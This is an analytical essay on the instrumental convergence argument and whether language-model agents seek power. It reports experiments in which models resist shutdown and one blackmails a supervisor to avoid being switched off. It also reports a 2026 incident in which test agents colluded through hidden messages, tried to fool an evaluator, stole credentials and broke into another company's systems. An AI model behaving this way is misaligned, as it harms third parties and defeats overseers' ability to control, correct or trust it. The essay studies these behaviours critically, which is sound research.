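# What Instrumental Convergence Arguments Reveal if Language-Model Agents Do Not Seek Power

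## The instrumental convergence argument and the supposition that tests it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals will tend to pursue the same means. In this literature, an agent is anything, whether a person or a machine, that picks actions to bring something about. A final goal is what an agent supposedly wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues to achieve something else. For example, a painter and a cancer researcher want very different things, but both can use money to get them.

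The thesis matters to the debate about AI because some of these means look dangerous in a machine. If nearly any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running, gather resources and stop people from interfering, then a system with a harmless goal may still act harmfully. The argument from power-seeking rests on this thesis, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) counts that argument as one of the two most central arguments that AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

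The first versions of the instrumental convergence argument were about chess robots and paperclip makers. Many of the AI agents that companies now deploy are language models, which are made quite differently, and whether they seek power is still disputed. If they do not, some people would say that the argument survives untouched, and others that it had already failed. It is also possible that the argument would fail in an instructive way.

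### The argument as Omohundro and Bostrom gave it

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was the first to make the case at length, in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The printed version (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. He claimed that without special precautions, even this robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety.

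Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, sets out the steps of the argument. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He argued that the same pressures would act on every such system, whatever its goal and whether it ran on neural networks or theorem provers. More efficient algorithms would improve all of the system's later performance, so it has reason to improve itself. Changing its goal would make its whole future go badly by the standard of its present goal, so it has reason to clarify that goal and protect it. A chess-playing robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so it has reason to stay on. More space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a system also has reason to acquire them.

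In the talk, Omohundro appealed to a theorem from economics about expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, measured on a single numerical scale and weighted by their probability. An agent whose choices do not fit the pattern of maximising expected utility can be exploited. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro argued that a system able to examine and rewrite itself would find and remove such faults, and would come to behave more and more like a rational economic agent. On his account, enough self-improvement turns a system into one that optimises a definite goal, almost regardless of how it started out.

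Later writers usually quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defended two theses, which he returned to in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might care about nothing except the decimals of pi, so we can't assume that a machine will want good things because it is intelligent. His instrumental convergence thesis offers a way to predict what such a machine will do anyway. Bostrom argues that several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

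Bostrom named five instrumental goals. The first is self-preservation, because an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which cannot do so if it is dead and therefore has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. The second is "goal-content integrity", the preservation of one's present final goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. The third is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions, and the fourth is technological perfection, because better technology produces more from the same inputs. The fifth is the acquisition of resources.

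Bostrom qualified all of these more carefully than his reputation suggests. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise that others can trust. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. His example is the sea squirt larva, which settles on a rock and then digests part of its brain. New technology may not be worth the effort of obtaining it and learning to use it. An agent that can't gather resources easily, or that has strong rivals, may do better not to seek more. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, denying that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

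The hedges do not remove the worry, and a modest goal is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less assurance than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if it gives up nothing it cares about by checking.

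Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but most do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Similarly, an agent that seeks power for instrumental reasons need not enjoy power or value it for its own sake.

Later writers used "power" as a name for what several of the five headings have in common, though it is not a heading itself. In the ordinary sense, power is control over resources or people, and power-seeking is acting to gain or keep it. Bostrom's own conclusion comes close to describing power-seeking in this sense. He concludes that an agent whose only goal was to calculate pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself.

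### Why "it would help" does not mean "it will happen"

Bostrom's thesis consists of two claims, the first of which is said to imply the second. Thorstad calls the first Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help to achieve most final goals in most situations. He calls the second Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Much of the literature argues for Goal Realization and then assumes Goal Pursuit without arguing for it.

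The second claim does not follow from the first. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, which is generally friendly to the thesis, gives the example of someone who wants to get to San Francisco. They could get there by paying the article's author $20,000 for a plane ticket, but an airline will sell them one for $400, so nobody should expect them to pay $20,000. To predict that an agent will use some means, one has to believe that no plan without it does better, not just that it beats doing nothing. This is fairly easy to believe of something as broad as "acquire resources", but not of "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes". The same doubt arises for any particular way of getting power that a person thinks of.

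Thorstad's own reason for separating the claims is that agents usually have more than one goal. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He also notes, without pursuing the point, that many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume that an artificial agent has goals and optimises them.

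These gaps are easy to miss. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once someone has turned you off, then you should try to prevent that. He found the logic so simple that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, and was baffled that clever adults kept disputing it. But "should" can mean two things here. It can mean that trying to stay on is good advice for anyone with that goal, which is hard to deny. It can also mean that a real chess robot can be expected to try to stay on, which depends on how the robot chooses its actions.

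Alexander Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, now makes this point in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). He argues that even if most plans that achieve most goals involve power, nobody can forecast bad outcomes from that without some view of how an AI system tends to select its plans. He objects to the popular idea that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and has nothing to do with the psychology of AI systems.

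Defenders can reply that the thesis was never a forecast. The LessWrong article describes it as a claim about the whole range of possible agents, and states explicitly that it makes no prediction about what happens in any particular research laboratory. But a claim about possible agents gives no reason to worry about an actual agent without a further premise about what that agent is like.

### Decision processes in plain words

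Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with mathematics, using the following terms. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and in these results it represents a goal, with higher numbers for states that better satisfy that goal. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, the acts available in each, a rule for which state follows which act, a reward function, and a discount rate. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the act.

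The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a policy leads through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its value is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and an optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

A small version of the coffee robot example has four states: at the desk, in the kitchen, coffee delivered, and off. From the desk, the robot can go to the kitchen or switch itself off. From the kitchen, it can deliver the coffee. Once it has delivered the coffee or switched off, it stays in that state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 in "coffee delivered" and 0 everywhere else. Fetching the coffee takes two steps, so the reward starts at the third term and the policy's value is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Switching off has a value of 0. If the reward of 1 moves from "coffee delivered" to "off" and nothing else about the robot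 or the office changes, the optimal policy is to switch off at once, with a value of 9.

Turner and colleagues proved the best-known power-seeking theorem in 2021. A power-seeking theorem establishes that, under stated conditions on the structure of a decision process, most reward functions favour acts that keep options open over acts that close them off, such as entering a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. "Most" here means most of the ways of swapping rewards among states, as in the coffee example. "Power" means the average ability to achieve goals from a given state, which differs from control over resources or people.

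### Language-model agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is one running in a loop with tools. The model receives a task and writes an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. Other software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next action. This can continue for many steps. Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* describes the current practice as a user specifying a task and the model completing it without further input.

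Developers train the underlying model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It sees part of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After a vast number of such adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including text by people pursuing goals. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or attempts tasks. Human raters, another model, or automated software tests score the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of behaviour more frequent. Palisade Research notes that models explore a range of strategies in training and learn to get around obstacles.

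Nobody writes a final goal into the model during this process. The second stage uses the score as a reward, in something like the sense of the decision processes above, and the training algorithm uses it to change the parameters. The finished model contains the changed parameters, with no instruction to maximise the score. A system can also learn to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. Thorstad recounts a case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a simple game. The agent also learned to value collecting keys, and when there were plenty of them, it collected them and ignored the chests.

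Developers do write down what they want from their models. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented a first draft of a document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave and how it weighs competing aims. A later account, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, mentions a principle titled "No other objectives", which commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. This commitment describes what OpenAI trains for, not a line of code in which the model looks up its purpose, and it doesn't show how far that training succeeds.

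The chess robot in the classic argument has one goal from the day it is built, whereas a language-model agent gets its task from a prompt. The same model may book a flight in one conversation and repair a database in the next. It is not at all obvious that anything in it counts as a final goal.

### The supposition

The supposition is that language-model agents do not seek power as a means to goals of their own. "Power" here has its ordinary sense of control over resources or people. The supposition is only about what these agents do, so they may still be able to work out that power would be useful. In Thorstad's terms, it denies Goal Pursuit about power for this one class of agents and does not affect Goal Realization.

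The words "goals of their own" limit what counts as seeking power here. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might lack permission to open the file it needs, find an administrator's password in a log, and use it. The agent has then taken access that nobody gave it, and the system's owner has every reason to be angry. But if it did so only to finish the repair, would have stopped had the user withdrawn the task, and does not use the password afterwards, it has not sought power in the sense of the supposition. An agent that stored the password in case it was useful for its next task, whatever that might be, would be much harder to reconcile with the supposition.

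The coffee robot shows how small this distinction can be. Fetching coffee is also an assigned task, and the robot disables its off switch to complete it. In the classic argument the distinction makes no difference, because fetching coffee is the robot's final and only goal. A language-model agent's assigned task can differ from its own goals, if it has any. So an agent could fit the supposition and still be unsafe, because it could resist interruption in the middle of a task or do serious damage while completing one.

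The supposition may also be false. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the attack, later said that the agents did many things for broad, opportunistic reasons of the instrumental-convergence type. Others attribute such behaviour to the pursuit of an assigned task, and we need to sort the evidence before we can say how much of it counts against the supposition.

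If we grant the supposition for the sake of argument, three assumptions become suspect. The first is that a distribution over reward functions, which weights all the goals an agent might have had, is a good guide to what real agents will do. The second is that a system either has or lacks goal-directedness, the extent to which the pursuit of some goal explains or predicts its behaviour. The third, implicit in talk of "final goals", is that every agent has such goals and that they are distinct from the means it uses.

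## Whether current language-model agents seek power

Researchers have put language models in situations where power would be useful to them, and in a few cases agents have taken power without anyone setting up the situation. Models have avoided being shut down, one has tried blackmail, and hundreds of agents have broken into another company's systems. Whether any of these cases refutes the supposition that language-model agents do not seek power depends on whether the agents took power to serve their own goals, to do a job someone gave them, or for no further purpose.

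### Shutdown and blackmail in the laboratory

Palisade Research ran the best-known test of whether models resist shutdown. Its researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a short command to fetch the next one. Partway through, they warned the model that its next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

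The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. This cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that the model should comply even if the shutdown interfered with its current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only after they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad finds the high initial rates of resistance unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and nothing suggested that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Grok 4's persistence surprises him more, but he doubts that it reveals much about catastrophes. The study tested only one task, which involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance came from a single model that already had a poor reputation for safety. Clearer instructions also seem to make the resistance go away.

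The point about Grok 4 holds only when the researchers have told the models to comply, so it is less reassuring than it seems. Without that instruction, the three most capable models resisted nearly every time. If resistance rises with capability, good behaviour in weaker models is poor evidence about how their successors will behave.

The evidence about instructions comes from *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which describes the Google DeepMind interpretability team's own version of the experiment. The team told Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep fetching problems until it received the message "Done", and then to submit all its answers. At the third problem, the model learned that its next request would shut it down, so obeying meant never submitting anything. The team ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem.

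| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown notice might appear and that it must comply | 84% |
| In advance, that allowing the shutdown mattered more than anything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after the team wiped it | 100% |
| Nothing until it had submitted its answers, and then to shut down | 100% |

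When Gemini had received the advance warning and still did not comply, it always wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to complete its task, or at least avoid losing its progress. The clearest instructions worked just as well on o3 and o4-mini. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 samples, even when the researchers said that a newer model would replace them.

The last two rows of the table bear most directly on the supposition. An agent with goals of its own should dislike deletion and replacement even more than an ordinary shutdown, but the threat made no difference. Such an agent should also want to keep running after it has finished somebody else's maths problems, but Gemini shut down every time. In the other versions, the power it sought was a little more time to complete the assigned task.

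Google DeepMind concludes more modestly that the results leave room for a mild preference for self-preservation, which this environment is too noisy to measure. Palisade had also tried clarifying its instructions, but this did not eliminate the resistance. The DeepMind team also found Palisade's wording less effective when it tried it in its own environment, so quite small differences in phrasing matter. A perfect score over 1,000 episodes also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that resisted in three of every thousand episodes would still have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in a run of that length.

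One commenter on the post argues that the explanation from ambiguity misses the interesting point, which is that a model avoiding shutdown to finish its maths has followed the logic of instrumental convergence. An explicit instruction can outweigh this reasoning in one case, but nobody can write one against every harmful act that happens to be useful. The commenter also expects the reasoning to grow stronger as companies use reinforcement learning to train models on longer tasks.

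One of the investigators replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow version, a model resists shutdown only as long as shutdown would stop it from completing a particular task. In the general version, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The investigator thinks the narrow version and ordinary instruction-following are enough to explain everything in the experiment. The commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that a convergent goal is simply one that helps with many different tasks, and that a model only has to think harder to notice how many.

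Narrow instrumental convergence is compatible with the supposition that language-model agents do not seek power, because the goal is the user's. The experiment gives no reason to believe that these models want to survive for purposes of their own. But the commenter is right that this is only limited reassurance, because a working agent nearly always has a task and therefore a narrow reason to stay on.

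Reported rates of resistance also depend on how each study defines it. Palisade counted a model as resisting only if it got past the shutdown, while the DeepMind team counted anything other than immediate compliance, including attempts to save results or submit early. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a scoring guide that treats offers to finish tasks, export data or write handover notes as cooperation. Under this guide, resistance begins when a model acts against the shutdown itself, such as by pleading, bargaining or playing on the user's guilt. Much of the 93% non-compliance in the first row of the table would probably be rated milder under this guide. But the guide also gives its highest resistance score to a model that only says, in answer to a hypothetical question, that it would try to prevent its shutdown.

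Anthropic's blackmail test is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. As Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The case drew attention when Anthropic first disclosed it, and it is a central example in the company's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025).

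In this experiment, Claude 4 used leverage over a person to stay in operation, which is power-seeking in the ordinary sense. But the scenario included both a threat to the model and the leverage to counter it. The model learned from a great deal of fiction, including stories with this plot, and blackmail is an obvious way to continue them. We cannot tell from the blackmail alone whether Claude 4 was protecting a goal of its own, protecting its work, or continuing a story.

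Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites shutdown avoidance as a sign of how little developers control their models. But he acknowledges in a Persuasion interview, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that it happened in "somewhat contrived lab conditions".

Another way to test models is to look for instrumental goals across many prompts. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for this and examines whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue such goals. According to the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *InstrumentalEval*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, a second language model reads each response and uses a rubric to look for self-preservation, resource acquisition, power-seeking and strategic deception.

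He and colleagues chose a good comparison. If models with more reinforcement learning wrote more about acquiring power, that would be some evidence that they had learned its usefulness from being rewarded for success, and were not just imitating people. But the benchmark measures what a model writes in response to a prompt, and a model can write a plan to seize resources without being disposed to carry it out. The grader also has to decide what counts as seeking power, a difficulty the shutdown tests share.

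### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a particular program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data proving that the break-in worked. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

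The main outside account of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had about 1,300 transcripts to study. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

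The trouble began when agents received impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could work out the correct flag without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly.

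As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag immediately. Instead, they spent days trying to fool a nonexistent examiner and went into Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about how it worked.

METR classified the reasons, often more than one per agent, that appeared in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 were interested in the scorer, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was understanding or accessing the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. So most of these agents sought access as a means to a passing score. This is close to pursuing the assigned task, though the instructions had allowed agents to use only the specified weakness, and many had given up on doing the task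 properly.

The agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, so unclear instructions do not explain this case as they explain the maths test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the sample of transcripts that METR checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was intended as part of the task. Ethical doubts generally made very little difference to what the agents did, although one agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another declined to restart or delete the company's machines but continued to use its stolen credentials.

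Some of the other motives look more like those described by the instrumental convergence argument. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. One noted that the other agents had not prohibited using certain credentials outside Hugging Face, and considered itself free to find out what they gave access to. Agents later obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, but METR does not know what, if anything, they used it for.

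This is the strongest evidence so far against the supposition that language-model agents do not seek power. It resembles the case of the agent that stores a password for later, and it fits Ajeya Cotra's remark about opportunistic reasons. But there is no sign that the access was meant to serve a goal of the agents' own. When their reasoning named a purpose, it usually concerned the scorer, the task, or the other agents.

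The agents' attitude to their own survival fits the classic picture worst. Several of the group's experiments required an agent to risk crashing or failing its own task. Some agents volunteered, and others recruited volunteers, usually from agents with little budget left. In one case, the agent in charge gave permission only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to proceed. Another agent worried about giving up its very large remaining budget, but eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

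Not all of them were so willing. One agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, before apparently deciding to honour its promise. Another removed an experiment it had set up because it judged the risk to its own task outweighed what the group would learn. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag they should not have seen.

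These sacrifices are compatible with Bostrom's argument, since he treats self-preservation only as a means. An agent that cares about the group's success can decide to end its own run because doing so helps the group, which is the kind of reasoning he describes. The sacrifices are therefore evidence against a built-in survival drive, but they do not show that the agents could not reason about means and ends.

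It is also unclear whose goal the agents were serving. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to help one another cheat, but in most cases they shared what they discovered with no clear benefit to their own tasks. METR did not notice agents taking advantage of others' work without contributing. Agents wrote in their chains of thought about helping "peers" and strengthening the "collective". This behavior does not clearly serve either an assigned task or a final goal of the agent's own.

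An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents' readiness to cooperate might come from training, because the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If so, OpenAI had taught the agents to help other agents, and they did so in the wrong setting. The investigation did not test this idea, but it recorded that improvised message boards had also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the readiness to cooperate may not be unique to one model.

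Commentators have interpreted the incident differently. One of the investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, with communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator as useful ways to do so. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* argues that cheating is the predictable result of training agents with reinforcement learning, which relentlessly pursues imperfect measures such as task completion and benchmark scores. The article quotes an agent's justification for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

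The reader's explanation is a version of narrow instrumental convergence. It makes the incident less mysterious, but it still implies that an agent pursuing an ordinary task may seek access and conceal what it does because doing so is useful. The explanation from training is more of an alternative to instrumental convergence, because a trained habit of seeking high scores could produce the same behaviour even if no agent ever worked out that access would help.

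The figures about motives may be unreliable. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and copies of the model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they did not have time to check the classification of the 100 agents in detail. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate questions like these after such incidents, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

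### When agents leave power alone

If later models pass every test and cause no more incidents, that would support the supposition that language-model agents do not seek power. It would not explain why they behaved well, and what we should expect from the next generation depends partly on the reason.

Models that comply with shutdown might be too weak to resist it. A model that never detects a conflict between shutdown and its task, or cannot find a way around the shutdown, will comply whatever its goals. The pattern in Palisade's results makes this explanation plausible for the less capable models. It does not explain the perfect scores in the DeepMind experiments well, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini had all tried to avoid shutdown under vaguer instructions, so they were able to attempt it.

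Training is a better explanation of those scores. Companies train models to follow instructions, and these models complied once the instructions were clear. The commenter who disagreed with Google DeepMind thinks the models recognised the value of staying on but gave more weight to what the user had told them. Omohundro claimed that the drives he described would appear unless someone explicitly counteracted them. If training counteracts them, an advocate of the instrumental convergence argument can accept the perfect scores and would predict that resistance will return wherever the training is weak or the instructions don't cover the situation.

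Experiments can partly test this. If a learned preference for obedience is holding back a tendency to seek power, the tendency should appear when there is nothing to obey. In the first version of the DeepMind experiment, the model had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and it almost never complied at once. But it also had an unfinished task, so the result could reflect either a tendency of its own or obedience to the user's request. A better test would give an agent no unfinished task, no instruction about shutdown, and an easy way to stay on.

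Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the DeepMind experiments, suspicion accompanied bad behaviour, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave well under observation and badly elsewhere. Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the episodes in which it did not comply, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after an advance warning. The model often seems to have treated getting around the shutdown as the puzzle the researchers wanted it to solve.

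These percentages cover only the episodes in which the model failed to comply. Without figures for the episodes in which it complied, we can't tell whether suspicion made resistance more likely. But the percentages do show that a staged test can mislead in both directions. The Hugging Face agents also knew they were taking a test, and they still attacked a real company, so it would be a mistake to dismiss what an agent does in a test as make-believe.

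Finally, the agents might have no goals for which power would be useful. If a model has no goals beyond its current task, it has no instrumental reason to stay on once the task is over. This is what happened when the DeepMind team asked for the shutdown after the maths. Of the possible explanations for the absence of power-seeking, this one best fits the supposition that agents do not seek power. But it does not guarantee that a system will not seek power if its tasks last for months or it has acquired goals that outlast them.

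### When agents take power out of habit

Power-seeking behaviour can also be misleading evidence for the instrumental convergence argument, because it need not come from reasoning about means and ends. Brad Taylor argued in November 2026 that it may come from imitation or from habits acquired in training. If he is right, even many alarming incidents would not confirm the argument, though they would still be reason to worry.

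A story about GPT-4 shows how easily an audience can read reasoning into a model's behavior. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* reports from the transcripts that researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone, told it that it had an account on the website TaskRabbit, and gave it a false name and a credit card. They reminded it of the plan when it lost track. In a popular version, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, GPT-4 hired a human worker through TaskRabbit because it could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, and it lied to the worker about having a vision impairment.

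The model did make up the vision impairment. Nautilus argues that this was statistically likely text, since the internet has many accounts of blind and partially sighted people struggling with such puzzles. A system that continues text plausibly will sometimes produce a plausible lie, and it can do so without predicting the lie's effect. The model's blackmail might also have been a plausible continuation of the text, produced without predicting its effect.

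Imitation is a less convincing explanation for behaviour that lasts longer and adapts more to obstacles. The Hugging Face agents ran experiments for days, dropped methods that failed and built new tools when they needed them. It is hard to find many human documents they could have been copying. Habits learned in training can explain more of this behaviour, because reinforcement learning rewards this sort of persistence.

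*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* provides some evidence that models can pick up the habit of cheating. It describes four "vulnerability games", training environments that each contained a loophole, such as an imperfect measure of success or a model's evaluation of itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to, because doing so earned them more reward. A model with this history might habitually look for a weakness in the scoring of a new task.

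Habit and reasoning lead to different predictions. An agent that seeks access because it has worked out that access will help should stop seeking it when it no longer helps. An agent acting from habit would be more likely to continue. Shutdown resistance in the DeepMind experiments disappeared when the team removed the unfinished task, which suggests that the resistance depended on what the models were trying to do. One of the chief coordinators among the ExploitGym agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it was trying to break into. When other agents found no evidence of a connection, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. METR cautions that the agent's run ended shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

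Another agent came across the messages and promptly proposed to join an existing project. METR found that agents often did this without much thought about whether it would help their own task. This looks more like a habit of cooperation, or like going along with the crowd. The incident probably involved both kinds of agent, and a single agent may well have acted from both kinds of cause.

An agent might also value power for its own sake, a possibility Alexander Turner raised in a November 2024 LessWrong post, *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*. Training could in principle produce such an agent by rewarding it for acquiring access so often that it comes to seek access whether or not it has a use for it. This would be a strange counterexample to the instrumental convergence argument, because the agent would show the predicted behavior for a reason that is not part of the argument. Even if it stole passwords,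 it would satisfy the supposition, because it would not be seeking power as a means to anything.

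## The view that the argument survives because it is conditional

Suppose that language-model agents do not seek power. A defender of the instrumental convergence argument can reply that it describes what a capable agent with suitable goals would do, and that today's agents may lack the capability or the goals. If they lack either, their behavior is not evidence against the argument, just as a glass standing safely on a shelf is not evidence against the claim that glasses break when they fall on stone.

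Nobody treats the fact that a pocket calculator doesn't seek power as evidence against the argument, because a calculator obviously doesn't meet the argument's condition. Whether a language-model agent also fails to meet it depends on what the condition is, which defenders of the argument have not always specified.

An older LessWrong post, *Against Instrumental Convergence*, argues that most possible minds would not seek power at all. If we searched at random for a mind that could run a paperclip factory, we would probably find one that runs the factory well enough to pass our test and then sits idle or thinks about something unrelated. One commenter replied that the thesis applies to anything that reasons backwards from an outcome to the steps that lead to it, since such a system can notice that power makes more outcomes possible. But a chess program reasons backwards from checkmate and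 does not resist being switched off, because it considers only chess moves. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone said that instrumental convergence "mostly applies to AIs that we have to worry about". This claim is easy to defend, but we learn very little from it if the AIs we have to worry about are simply the ones that seek power.

Nate Soares made the condition more specific in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He was answering people who said that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who had predicted "agents" would change their minds. He says that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We would not normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry to load itself with apples,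 and plugged itself in.

The models of 2023 were poor at long tasks such as large engineering projects. Soares argued that this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact. Long projects in a complicated world keep going wrong in unexpected ways, so a system that finishes one has to keep returning to its target. On this view, a believer in instrumental convergence should expect agents to be harmless for as long as they are bad at long tasks.

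That defence was easier to make in 2023 than it is now, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for days despite repeated setbacks. A defender who grants that language-model agents do not seek power can no longer explain this by saying that they give up when things get difficult. The defender has to say that they lack something else, such as goals that outlast the task.

### Tarsney's random agents

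*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) states the condition most carefully. It represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses the branch, at others chance determines it, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome a definite probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery, so the strategies available at each position give the agent a menu of lotteries.

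The agent has a utility function that gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and it always chooses a lottery with the highest expected utility. Tarsney acknowledges that this is a substantial assumption. He is also sceptical of the argument, similar to Omohundro's, that enough optimisation will turn any system into such an agent.

To represent ignorance about an agent's final goals, he imagines that its utility function is random, and places three conditions on the probabilities:

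- Any assignment of values to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same values shuffled among the outcomes.
- Every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some chance of containing the agent's.
- The agent has zero probability of being indifferent between all outcomes, because it would then have no goals.

He calls the result a random agent. Suppose it must choose between two positions, one of which ranks higher by some standard. The standard is a *weakly* convergent instrumental goal if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every probability distribution that meets the three conditions.

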